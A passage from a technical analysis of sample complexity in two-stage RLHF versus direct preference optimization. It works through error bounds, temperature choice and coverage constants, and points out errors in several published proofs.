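The uniform bound allows for the worst case. In the setting of Nika and colleagues, where the reference policy is log-linear and every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features, the error can be much smaller. The earlier derivation of the regularized optimum applies to each prompt separately, so for any policy π,

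V̂_m(π) = (1/m) Σ_j [ β log Ẑ(x_j) − β KL( π(· | x_j) ‖ π°(· | x_j) ) ],

where Ẑ is Z computed with r̂ and does not depend on π. The policy π° makes every KL term zero, so it maximizes the sample objective whichever prompts the developer drew. Any other maximizer must also make every term zero, and so must agree with π° on all m prompts.

Two log-linear policies with weights θ and θ° agree on a prompt exactly when (θ − θ°) · (ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, y′)) = 0 for every pair of responses. If the feature differences at the sampled prompts span all d_P dimensions, the only solution is θ = θ°, and the sampling error is zero. The first stage cannot eliminate its sampling error this way because its labels are noisy. In the second stage the reward model's scores have no noise, so enough prompts determine θ° exactly, just as two points determine a line.

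A prompt with Y responses provides at most Y − 1 independent differences, so identifying the weights takes at least d_P/(Y − 1) prompts. With two responses per prompt and 1,000 policy features, the minimum is 1,000 prompts. With fewer, some maximizers of the sample objective are wrong on new prompts. For instance, if no sampled prompt involves medicine, the sample doesn't determine the weights that matter only for medical questions.

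The result of Nika and colleagues can therefore hold if the prompts identify the weights, even though Lemma A.2 does not prove it. If π° lies outside the policy class, the best weights differ between prompts and the sampling error returns. Classical large-sample theory gives an expected loss of about tr(H⁻¹G)/(2m), where H is the curvature of the objective at its maximum and G is the covariance of the gradient there across prompts. When the class contains π°, each prompt's gradient is zero at the maximum, so G is zero. When G is about as large as H, the loss is about d_P/(2m), which is still well below √(d_P/m) for large m.

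### A threshold on the number of prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study this stage in detail in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume the true reward is known, so their sample size is the number of prompts and doesn't include human labels. Their results still apply to two-stage RLHF, because with independent prompts the fitted reward r̂ can replace the true one. The results then describe how far π̂ falls short of π°, and the error in r̂ is additional.

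Their policies have the form μ(y | x) exp(θ · φ(x, y)), up to normalization, with the same d features as the reward. They also set β to 1 by dividing the reward by β. Theorem 1 assumes that the covariance of the features under the policy, averaged over prompts, has no eigenvalue below some s > 0, for any θ in the search region. If feature vectors have length at most C and the region has radius R, the true weights are the only stationary point in the region, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

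m > (128 C⁴ / s²) ( log(1/δ) + d log(432 R C⁵ / s²) ).

Read quickly, the formula suggests that the number of prompts grows in proportion to d. But s depends on d as well. The sum of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix is its trace, which is at most the average squared length of the feature vectors, and hence at most C². All d eigenvalues are at least s, so d·s ≤ C² and

s ≤ C²/d.

The factor C⁴/s² is therefore at least d², and the threshold is at least 128 d³ log(432 R C d²). For C = 1, R = 3, δ = 0.05 and d = 1,000, this bound is about 2.7 trillion prompts.

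The number of prompts needed is usually far smaller than the formula gives. Li and colleagues test the theorem in a simulation with 20 orthogonal directions, where each prompt covers one direction and the sample identifies the weights once every direction has appeared. They make one direction rarer than the others and run 10,000 trials for each setting. If all 20 directions were equally likely, 117 prompts would include every one with probability at least 0.95. With R = 1, the formula gives about 81 million. The formula grows with the square of 1/s, whereas the number of prompts needed to see a rare direction grows only as the inverse of its frequency.

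### Fewer prompts than directions

When the prompts do not cover every direction, identification is impossible, and Li and colleagues bound the loss instead. They assume feature coverage, meaning that any feature vector is a combination of directions present in the sample plus a remainder of length at most ε_m, with ε_m shrinking at least as fast as 1/m. Theorem 3 then bounds the regularized gap by

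(Γ₁/m + 2RC √(Γ₁/m)) log(m) log(2/δ) + 6RC √(log(2/δ)/m) + 3RC √(2 log(4/δ)/m).

The rate is m^(−1/2), apart from logarithms. They call it dimension-free, since d does not appear. The constant Γ₁ is the largest value, over datasets S and S′ that differ in one prompt, of

4mRε_m + 8RC³ λ_max / (λ_min λ′_min).

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of the feature covariance in S at the weights fitted to S, and λ′_min is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the same covariance at the weights fitted to S′.

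Both parts of Γ₁ can depend on dimension. Suppose the prompts in S cover k directions. By the trace argument, λ′_min is at most C²/k. Since λ_max/λ_min is at least 1, Γ₁ is at least 8RCk, and the main term of the theorem is at least of order √(k/m). If the sample covers all d_P directions, this lower bound is of order √(d_P/m), the same as the uniform bound.

The term 4mRε_m behaves similarly. If the features are d orthogonal vectors of length C and each prompt has two responses, then slightly fewer than d/2 prompts must miss at least one vector, so ε_m is still C and the term is about 2RCd. The bound is independent of dimension only if the number of directions the features occupy stays fixed as d grows. Li and colleagues argue that language-model features lie near a low-dimensional surface, in which case k could be much smaller than d_P.

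The paper tests the theorem in simulations, with features confined to 24 directions of a 32-dimensional space or 32 directions of a 38-dimensional one. The training sets have 7 to 22 prompts with two responses each, and the result is measured on a further 15,000 prompts. The paper reports that the gap follows m^(−1/2) in both settings. These simulations do little to test whether the gap is independent of dimension, because a gap proportional to √d would differ by only about 15% between 24 and 32 directions. They also don't reach the point where the sampling error vanishes, since each prompt adds at most one direction and 22 prompts cannot cover 24.

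### How many gradient steps

The analysis so far assumes that the second stage finds the exact maximum of the sample objective. In practice, this stage takes gradient steps on an objective that is not concave. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this is true even for tabular policies, which have a separate weight for every response to every prompt, and that the lack of concavity makes it hard to guarantee efficient optimization. The objective levels off as a policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, whereas a concave function with a single peak cannot level off away from that peak.

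When the log-linear policy class contains the optimum, though, every stationary point of the sample objective is a global maximum. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of this objective is V_S(θ)(θ* − θ), where V_S(θ) is the average feature covariance over the sampled prompts and θ* is the vector of true weights. Wherever the gradient is zero, the policy agrees with the optimum on every sampled prompt.

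Convergence rates for T steps follow from the size of the gradient. The regularized gap is of order T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2) for gradient ascent, which uses all m prompts at each step, and T^(−1/8) + m^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one. To reduce the optimization error to the level of the sampling error, gradient ascent needs m² steps and stochastic gradient ascent needs m⁴. With 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps.

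These counts are pessimistic for gradient ascent. By the gradient formula, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error θ − θ* by I − ηV_S(θ), so the error shrinks geometrically in every direction that the prompts cover. With C = 1 and R = 3, the theorem's learning rate is 1/25. If there are 1,000 covered directions with equal eigenvalues of 1/1,000, each step removes 1/25,000 of the error, and about 115,000 steps reduce it a hundredfold. Gradient ascent doesn't change θ in directions that no prompt covers, so a policy that starts at μ stays at μ in those directions.

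Nika and colleagues also prove geometric convergence rates. Up to constants, their error after t steps is (1 − 1/n)^t for the reward weights (Theorem 5.1), e^(−t)/β for the policy stage (Theorem 5.2) and (1 − β/n)^t/β for DPO (Theorem 5.3). The proof of the first rate wrongly bounds the gradient away from zero everywhere, although the gradient is zero at a minimum inside the allowed region. Convergence is still geometric because the loss is curved in every direction the data cover, but its speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of M.

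The policy stage has the fastest rate of the three. This rate relies on an update, similar to natural policy gradient, that multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of a matrix built from the policy features. It also needs the strong assumption that the matrix of policy features, which has d_P rows and one column for each of the Y responses to each of the m sampled prompts, has full column rank. This requires mY ≤ d_P. With 1,000 policy features and two responses per prompt, it allows at most 500 prompts, and for a language model Y alone is far larger than d_P. Identifying the policy weights exactly requires m(Y − 1) ≥ d_P, so no sample can satisfy both this condition and the assumption behind the fast rate.

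### The running example

For the running example, the table adds the worst-case second-stage error to the reward-stage error of 0.032, again with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Prompts, m | Second stage, √(d_P/m) | Sum with the reward stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.348 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

If the developer reuses the 10,000 prompts from the comparisons, the second stage contributes ten times as much error as the first, and the advantage of a small reward model disappears from the bound. The two terms are equal when d_P/m = d_R/n, that is, when

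m = n · d_P/d_R = 1,000,000.

Each additional human comparison therefore calls for another 100 prompts if the second stage is not to dominate.

These figures describe a worst case that the example does not reach, because it satisfies the conditions under which the sampling error vanishes. A thousand well-chosen prompts with two responses each would identify every policy weight. The developer could even do without prompts, because writing the fitted reward r̂ as v̂ · ψ(x, y) gives π° directly, with weights θ_μ + v̂/β. A neural network whose features change during training has no such formula, so the developer has to find the policy by gradient steps on sampled prompts.

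## Direct preference optimization and its dependence on policy dimension

DPO in effect learns the reward as a weighted sum v · ψ of the policy features, so it must fit d_P weights to the comparisons. In the running example, DPO must use the 10,000 labels to estimate 1,000 weights instead of ten.

### When DPO can represent the optimum

Lemma 4.1 of Nika and colleagues gives three conditions under which the regularized optimum π_β belongs to the log-linear class. The true reward must be linear, the reference policy must be log-linear, and every reward feature must be a linear combination of policy features. If conciseness is a reward feature, some weighted sum of the policy features must equal conciseness for every prompt and response. The running example meets all three conditions.

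Under these conditions the true reward equals v · ψ for some v, and the optimum, as shown earlier, has weights

θ* = θ_μ + v/β.

The printed proof of the lemma drops the factor 1/β. The lemma's assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in every comparison and every policy.

If the conditions fail, more labels do not fix the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, among those its policy class can express. Each pair of responses is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

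Their example has one prompt, three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single weight θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so no value of θ puts the responses in the right order. The result of DPO then depends on which pairs the annotators compare. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO matches the difference in their true rewards and sets βθ close to 1. The policy moves away from the best response, and at β = 10 its average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, βθ is about −0.43 and the policy moves toward the best response.

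### Estimating the implicit reward

The DPO loss does not contain β when written in terms of v, so the fitted vector v̂ is the same at every temperature, provided the length limit B does not bind. Let M_P be the covariance matrix of the feature differences Δψ_i. The argument for the reward-learning stage applies with ψ in place of φ, so the squared error ‖v̂ − v‖², measured in the norm of M_P, is of order d_P/n.

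According to large-sample theory, the typical error of a predicted reward difference in the running example is √(4d_P/n), or about 0.63. This is ten times the typical error for the ten-feature reward model, and true differences are never larger than 1.

Wills and colleagues show how to express this error as lost accuracy, where accuracy is how often a policy, compared with the reference, shifts probability toward the response that people prefer. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss. In large-sample theory the mean excess loss is d_P/(2n), so the shortfall is at most about √(d_P/n), or 32 percentage points in the example. That bound is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the best possible accuracy is then at most 73% and coin-tossing gives 50%. With 100,000 labels the bound would be 10 points.

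The temperature matters once v̂ becomes a policy. DPO returns the weights θ̃ = θ_μ + v̂/β, so it divides the error in v̂ by β as well:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖²_{M_P} = ‖v̂ − v‖²_{M_P} / β², which is of order d_P/(β²n).

An error of 0.63 in a reward difference changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of 3.5 at β = 0.5 and by a factor of more than 500 at β = 0.1.

Shah and colleagues find the same scaling in different notation. They divide each difference in quality by a noise level before applying the sigmoid, and their squared error is proportional to the square of that level. The DPO loss multiplies by β instead, so the noise level is 1/β and the squared error is proportional to 1/β². Nika and colleagues quote this result in their appendix (Theorem J.7) with d_P/(βn) instead of d_P/(β²n). Using d_P/(βn) would remove β from the final bound, so their Theorem 4.2 needs d_P/(β²n). They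 also write the number of weights as d_P + 1 because they count the offset J_i as an extra feature, but its coefficient is known, so d_P is enough.

### From weight error to the regularized gap

Theorem 4.2 bounds the suboptimality gap in terms of the error in the weights. As before, this gap is D plus the regularized gap. The regularized gap equals β KL(π_θ̃ ‖ π_θ*) because π_θ* is the optimum π_β.

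For log-linear policies this divergence has a simple form. Let A(θ) be the log-partition function, the average over prompts of the logarithm of the denominator in π_θ:

A(θ) = Σ_x ρ(x) log Σ_y exp(θ · ψ(x, y)).

Its gradient is the average feature vector of responses from π_θ. The log-ratio of the two policies at a response is (θ̃ − θ*) · ψ plus the difference between the two log-denominators. Averaging it over responses from π_θ̃ gives

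KL(π_θ̃ ‖ π_θ*) = A(θ*) − A(θ̃) − ∇A(θ̃) · (θ* − θ̃).

The right-hand side is the error from using the tangent to A at θ̃ to predict A(θ*). By Taylor's theorem, this error equals ½ h · H h, where h = θ̃ − θ* and H is the second-derivative matrix of A at some point between θ̃ and θ*. The error is therefore quadratic in the distance between the two points.

H is also the average covariance matrix of the policy features, so it has no eigenvalue above 1 when feature vectors have length at most 1. Nika and colleagues use the looser limit of 2, which gives

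G_β(π_θ̃) ≤ β ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

Multiplying β by a squared error of order d_P/(β²n) gives d_P/(βn), apart from coverage.

The error falls as 1/n because of the square, whereas the bound for the reward-learning stage falls as 1/√n. The slope of a smooth objective is zero at its optimum, so a small error in the weights produces a regularized gap proportional to the square of that error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a similar fast rate for other algorithms that maximize a KL-regularized reward. Once the target error ε is small enough, the number of samples they need grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The fast rate therefore comes from the regularized objective, and a method can achieve it while still learning a reward model.

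The bound on G_β uses the ordinary length of θ̃ − θ*, but the regression controls only its length in the norm of M_P. To pass from one to the other, the proof multiplies by the norm of (M_P + λI)⁻¹:

G_β(π_θ̃) ≤ β ‖(M_P + λI)⁻¹‖ ( ‖θ̃ − θ*‖²_{M_P} + 4λB² ).

Nika and colleagues define the coverage constant Λ_P as the norm of the inverse square root of M_P + λI, so the factor in the proof is Λ_P². The theorem nevertheless prints Λ_P:

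G(π_θ̃) = D(π_θ̃) + Θ( Λ_P (d_P + 1)/(βn) + βλΛ_P B² ).

The difference is large in high dimensions. Each squared feature difference is at most 4, so the eigenvalues of M_P sum to at most 4. The smallest is therefore at most 4/d_P, and when λ is negligible, Λ_P² is at least d_P/4. In the running example, Λ_P is at least 16 and Λ_P² is at least 250. With the correct factor, the upper bound is at least of order d_P²/(βn).

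The term with λ disappears if the differences between compared pairs cover every direction of feature space, because λ can then be zero. Otherwise λ must shrink as 1/n. Nika and colleagues say that any small λ works when β is of order 1/√n, but they hold B fixed. The optimal weights θ_μ + v/β grow as β falls, so B must grow roughly as 1/β, which makes the term proportional to λ/β.

### The lower bound

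To prove a lower bound, Nika and colleagues choose policy features that average to zero and span all d_P dimensions. A is then strongly convex, meaning its curvature in every direction is at least some κ > 0. The error of the tangent approximation is therefore at least (κ/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and Shah and colleagues' lower bound on the squared error implies that the regularized gap is at least of order κd_P/(βn).

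The proof treats κ as a constant, but κ is at most 1/d_P. This is because the curvature of A is the covariance of features of length at most 1, so its d_P eigenvalues sum to at most 1. The proof therefore gives a lower bound of order 1/(βn) at best, with no dependence on dimension. Since the corrected upper bound is at least of order d_P²/(βn), the two proofs do not settle how the error depends on d_P.

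A large-sample calculation gives a definite answer for a given problem. Suppose that annotators compare pairs of responses drawn from μ and that their preferences are close to even. Let V_μ be the average covariance of the policy features under μ. Two independent draws differ by twice the covariance, so M_P is about 2V_μ. Each label carries information p(1 − p), about 1/4, so the covariance matrix of θ̃ is about

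(4/(β²n)) M_P⁻¹ = (2/(β²n)) V_μ⁻¹.

The regularized gap is about (β/2) h · H h, with H taken at the optimum. Its mean is therefore

(β/2) · (2/(β²n)) · tr(H V_μ⁻¹) = tr(H V_μ⁻¹) / (βn).

If the features vary as much under π_β as under μ, then H = V_μ and the trace is d_P. The regularized gap is then d_P/(βn), with a constant of 1 and no coverage factor. So the rate in Theorem 4.2 is correct for well-covered problems, although neither half of its proof establishes that rate.

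The theorem also requires n to be at least of order tr(M_P†)/(βB²), where tr(M_P†) is the sum of the inverses of the nonzero eigenvalues of M_P. Theorem J.7 has β² instead of β in the denominator, which agrees with Shah and colleagues. In their paper, only the lower bound needs this condition. When labels are scarce, guessing weights of zero may give an error below d_P/(β²n), because the true weights have length at most B, and a lower bound of that size would then be false.

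With 1,000 features, tr(M_P†) is at least d_P²/4, or 250,000. Ignoring the constant, the condition requires at least 250,000 comparisons if βB = 1 and at least 2,500 if βB = 10. Whether the 10,000 labels in the running example are enough therefore depends on how large the norm of the weights can be.

### The bias and the choice of temperature

So far a higher temperature looks better, since d_P/(βn) falls as β rises. What limits β from above is the regularization bias D. The general bounds on D (Lemma 4.2) contain the divergence of the learned policy from μ, which nobody knows before training. For DPO, Lemma 4.3 replaces it with that of the optimum:

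D(π_θ̃) ≤ β KL(π_max ‖ μ) − β KL(π_β ‖ μ) + a remainder of order d_P/n^(3/2).

The remainder is 0.001 in the running example. The proof also produces a term of 2√(log(4/δ)/(2n)), which the lemma omits. This term is about 0.03 for δ = 0.05, which is small compared with DPO's other errors in this example.

Let K be the difference between the two divergences. Ignoring coverage and the remainder, the bound on the total gap is

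βK + d_P/(βn).

As β goes to zero, the bias disappears but d_P/(βn) grows without limit. Minimizing their sum over β gives β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where both terms equal √(K d_P/n). If K is a constant, β and the gap are both of order √(d_P/n), as Nika and colleagues conclude. In the running example with K = 1, β and each term are both √(1,000/10,000) ≈ 0.316.

| Temperature, β | Bias, βK | Regularized gap, d_P/(βn) | Sum |
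|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The smallest sum is 0.63, which is twice 0.316. The order notation drops the factor of 2. At β = 0.1, the bound exceeds the whole range of the reward.

K is not really a constant, because π_β approaches π_max as β falls. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and a uniform reference policy, a temperature of 0.316 gives a bias of only 0.04. A smaller bias allows a higher temperature. With d_P/n = 0.1, the sum of this bias and d_P/(βn) is smallest at a β just under 0.5. The sum there is about 0.32, half the smallest sum in the table. With a language model, K can also be far above 1, since μ may give the best response a tiny probability.

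Developers usually choose lower temperatures than the one in the table. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the range in standard implementations. If K = 1, a temperature of 0.1 is optimal when there are 100 comparisons per policy feature, and 0.01 when there are 10,000. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so these temperatures would be optimal at about 410,000 and 41 million comparisons, respectively.

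However, low temperatures need not be as harmful as the bound implies. The quadratic estimate is accurate only when the errors in the log-ratios are small, and at β = 0.1 in the running example they are about 6. As β goes to zero, the DPO policy picks the response with the highest implicit reward v̂ · ψ. Because DPO is reward learning on the policy's features, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the reward-learning stage also applies, and it bounds the regularized gap by a term of order Λ_P √(d_P/n) at every temperature. The 1/β growth therefore comes from the quadratic estimate, but both bounds depend on d_P.

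A low temperature makes coverage harder because it moves the optimum further from the responses that annotators compared. Kim and colleagues measure this difficulty by the smallest number C such that, in every direction, the feature covariance under the optimum is at most C times the covariance under μ. In the large-sample calculation, the regularized gap is at most about C d_P/(βn). C can grow exponentially with the distance between θ* and θ_μ, which is the length of v divided by β. In a one-prompt example that Kim and colleagues construct, μ puts nearly all its probability on one response, while the optimum spreads its probability almost evenly. For a reward range of 1, C in this example is of order e^(1/β), which is about 24 at β = 0.316 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

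No method that learns only from comparisons of responses drawn from μ can avoid this dependence on C on the hardest problems. Kim and colleagues show that DPO can reduce it by collecting new labels in rounds, each on responses from the latest policy. With one fixed dataset, estimating the weights to within ε takes on the order of C/ε² labels. With new labels in each round, C multiplies only a log(1/ε) term, and the 1/ε² term does not depend on C.

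## Comparing the two error bounds on equal terms

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by setting the bias D aside and placing √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF next to d_P/(βn) for DPO. They conclude that two-stage RLHF does better when d_R is far below d_P or when labels are scarce, and that DPO does better when n is much larger than the dimension and β stays fixed. The second conclusion follows from the exponents, because 1/n eventually falls below 1/√n whatever the constants. The two terms are equal at

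n = d_P² / (β² d_R).

Beyond 10 million comparisons in the running example at β = 0.1, the published rates give DPO with 1,000 weights a smaller error bound than a correct reward model with ten. This is hard to believe, since the ten-feature model is a special case of the 1,000-feature one and the extra weights only add noise.

### The same features in both models

A simple test is to give both methods the same features, so that φ = ψ and d_R = d_P = d. With a log-linear reference policy, the two logistic regressions are then identical. If both fits cap the parameter norm at the same value, v̂ = ω̂ on every dataset. If the second stage is also solved exactly, both methods return the same policy for every n and every β.

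Shi and colleagues make this observation for linear rewards and conclude that the two methods have the same sample complexity. They also prove a more general result for unlimited data (Proposition 6). If the reward class equals the class of implicit rewards, the two methods reach the same regularized value, even when neither class contains the true reward.

The published rates still differ. With d = 1,000 and β = 0.1, they give 0.316 for two-stage RLHF and 1 for DPO at 10,000 comparisons, 0.1 for both at 100,000, and 0.032 for two-stage RLHF and 0.01 for DPO at a million. Both figures are upper bounds on the error of the same policy, so the smaller one is the better bound in each case. The matching lower bounds do not contradict this, because the one for two-stage RLHF applies to the total gap G on the hardest problems, while the one for DPO applies to the regularized gap.

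### The missing bound for two-stage RLHF

If two-stage RLHF can share DPO's policy, it must also be able to share DPO's 1/n rate. The published proof misses this rate in its last step. With an exact second stage, the proof bounds the regularized gap by

Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y (π_β(y | x) − π̂(y | x)) (r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)).

It then bounds the reward error and the difference between the policies separately, and allows the policies to be as far apart as possible. But π̂ differs from π_β only because r̂ differs from r, so the policies get closer as the reward error shrinks, and the sum is a product of two small quantities.

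To make this exact, let q = r̂ − r be the reward error. For t between 0 and 1, define the policy

π_t(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + t q(x, y)) / β ).

At t = 0 this is π_β, and at t = 1 it is π̂. The derivative of log π_t with respect to t is (q − q̄_t)/β, where q̄_t is the mean of q over responses from π_t. The derivative of that mean is therefore

dq̄_t/dt = Σ_y π_t(y | x) q(x, y) (q(x, y) − q̄_t) / β = Var_t(q)/β,

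where Var_t(q) is the variance of q over responses from π_t. The sum above equals the total change in q̄_t from t = 0 to t = 1, averaged over prompts. Hence

G_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) ∫₀¹ E_x[ Var_t(q) ] dt.

The variance of the reward error is at most its mean square, so the regularized gap is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error on responses from the policies between π_β and π̂. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves an inequality of this form in Lemma 3.9.

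For linear rewards, q = e · φ, where e is the error in the fitted weights. As in the large-sample calculation for DPO, we assume that annotators compare pairs drawn from μ, that their preferences are close to even, and that the features vary about as much under π_t as under μ. Then Var_t(q), averaged over prompts, is about half of ‖e‖²_M, whose mean is 4d_R/n, so the bound is about 2d_R/(βn).

This is still twice as large as it needs to be. The proof dropped a difference that is zero or negative, and keeping it puts a factor of t inside the integral. For small errors this halves the result:

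G_β(π̂) ≈ d_R/(βn).

The constant is 1, as it was for DPO. The derivation assumes the second stage is exact, so a finite number of prompts m can still add error.

### The comparison

Each method now has a bound of each kind.

| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | Running example, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized (β small enough to make the bias negligible) | √(d_R/n) | √(d_P/n) | 0.032 against 0.316 |
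| Regularized (β fixed) | d_R/(βn) | d_P/(βn) | 0.01 against 1 |

The published comparison uses the two-stage bound from the first row and the DPO bound from the second. Within a row, the two bounds have the same powers of n and β and differ only in the dimension. The two-stage RLHF bound is smaller by a factor of √(d_P/d_R) in the first row and d_P/d_R in the second, or 10 and 100 in the example.

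Both rows bound the regularized gap, so the smaller entry applies. The regularized entry is smaller when β > √(d/n), or equivalently when n > d/β². At β = 0.1, this happens above 1,000 comparisons for two-stage RLHF and above 100,000 for DPO. Between these two sample sizes, the regularized entry applies to two-stage RLHF but not to DPO, so the ratio between their bounds changes with n.

| Comparisons, n | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | Ratio |
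|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.316 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

At 10 million comparisons, where the published rates are equal, the two-stage bound is 0.00001 and the DPO bound is 0.001.

Large-sample theory supports this comparison, which could mislead if it rested on upper bounds alone. When two models are both correct and one is a special case of the other, the smaller model estimates every reward difference at least as precisely as the larger one. The mean regularized gap is a weighted sum of the variances of those estimates. So with an exact second stage and enough data, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO on every problem where the reward features are linear combinations of the policy features. Nika and colleagues assume this relationship for DPO, so this result applies to their setting. The assumption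 also means that the reward model cannot have more independent features than the policy.

Two-stage RLHF's advantage comes from knowing which ten features matter. A developer with that knowledge could also run DPO with only ten free weights, by writing v · ψ as ω · φ, and would get the same policy. A reward model with all 1,000 features would lose the advantage.

The relevant row depends on what the developer wants. Shi and colleagues measure performance on the regularized objective because both methods aim at it and because this leaves out the bias of any regularized policy. A developer who cares only about true reward must also count that bias. If the bias is at most β, the smallest total for DPO is the 0.63 found earlier, at β = 0.316. For two-stage RLHF, the smallest total is 0.063, at β = 0.032. With two-stage RLHF, the developer can also take β toward zero and use the unregularized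 bound.

### Fast rates in the theory of regularized bandits

The regularized row belongs to a line of work on KL-regularized contextual bandits that began around 2023. Earlier analyses took the same step as the two-stage proof above, which is why they needed on the order of 1/ε² samples where *Sharp Analysis* needs 1/ε. That paper also proves a lower bound for learning from comparisons. To reach a regularized gap of ε, some problems require at least a constant times

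min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

comparisons, for β < 1/4 and ε < 1/256. Here N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε. For linear rewards with d features, log N is about d times a logarithm. Solving for ε gives an error of order

min( d/(βn), √(d/n) ),

the smaller of the two rows in the table. The change of regime at n = d/β² is therefore a property of the learning problem, and no cleverer algorithm can remove it for the whole class.

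The same change appears in a simpler setting. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of d options and sees a noisy numerical reward each time. Regret is the sum of the regularized gaps over n rounds. When β is at least √(d/n), the paper's algorithm has regret of order (d/β) log² n, or d/(βn) per round up to logarithms. When β is smaller, the regret is of order √(dn), or √(d/n) per round, and no longer depends on β. Lower bounds match both results up to logarithms. The best earlier bound, applied to this setting, grew as d² in the first case, so the linear dependence on d is recent even for the simplest bandit.

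For comparisons, the closest result to two-stage RLHF as developers practice it is Theorem 4 of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. The algorithm fits a Bradley–Terry reward by maximum likelihood and returns the regularized optimum for it, with no adjustment for uncertainty. If annotators compare pairs drawn from μ, the number of comparisons that suffices is

(6/β) e^(2/β + 1) log(N/δ) / ε.

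The 1/(βε) dependence is the fast rate. The exponential factor e^(2/β) is about 55 at β = 0.5 and about 490 million at β = 0.1. It comes from a worst-case limit on how far a regularized policy can move from μ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as μ does.

The derivation above gives a smaller factor. Since π_t is never more than e^(1/β) times μ, the variance of q under π_t is at most e^(1/β) times its variance under μ. The bound d_R/(βn) therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1, provided the fitted reward also lies between 0 and 1, which developers can ensure by clipping the reward model. *Sharp Analysis* notes that direct methods such as DPO have no comparable limit on the implicit reward.

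Collecting new labels reduces the penalty for moving away from μ. The algorithm in *Sharp Analysis* first collects comparisons on responses from μ and fits a preliminary policy, then collects more on responses from that policy. The first batch needs on the order of D² log N/β² comparisons, where D² is a coverage coefficient that is of order d at best. The second needs on the order of log N/(βε), with no coverage factor. With β = 0.1, D² = log N = d, and constants and other logarithms set to 1, the first batch is 10,000 comparisons for ten features and 100 million for 1,000.

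Later work has extended the fast rate. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that regret grows only polylogarithmically, with no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new data can still contradict what a learner has inferred from old data. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate when the arguments of the KL penalty are swapped to give KL(μ ‖ π). Neither result changes the comparison between d_R and d_P.

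### The dimension inside the coverage constants

The table leaves out coverage, as the published comparison does. The published theorems do contain Λ_R and Λ_P, and these constants depend on dimension. The eigenvalue argument that gave a lower limit on Λ_P also applies to Λ_R, so when λ is negligible

Λ_R ≥ √d_R / 2 and Λ_P ≥ √d_P / 2,

or 1.6 and 15.8 in the example. The printed rate Λ_R √(d_R/n) appears to grow as the square root of the dimension, but it is at least d_R/(2√n). The regularized bound contains the square of the constant and is at least d²/(4βn).

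| With the smallest possible coverage constants | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized, d/(2√n) | 0.05 | 5 |
| Regularized at β = 0.1, d²/(4βn) | 0.025 | 250 |

Rescaling the features doesn't help. If each feature had a typical size of 1, Λ would not need to grow with d. But the feature vectors would have length √d, so the bound on the distance between the policies' average features would also grow by a factor of √d.

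However, Λ often overstates the error. It is based on the worst case, where the learned and optimal policies differ in the direction that the data cover worst. Take two uncorrelated features whose variances are 0.5 and 0.0005 under μ, and nearly the same under the optimal policy. M then has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, so Λ² is 1,000 and the worst-direction bound is 2,000/(βn). The learner estimates the second weight badly, but responses hardly ever differ in that feature, so the error rarely matters. The large-sample formula weights each direction by the ratio of its variance under the optimal policy to its variance under μ. Both ratios are about 1, so the regularized gap is about 2/(βn).

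A coverage term for the optimal policy is therefore much smaller when that policy's responses are common in the data, even if other responses are rare. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove bounds with such a term in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. For a single prompt with a separate reward for each response, the coefficient for all policies is one over the smallest probability that μ gives any response. The coefficient for the optimal policy is the sum over responses of π_β(y)/μ(y).

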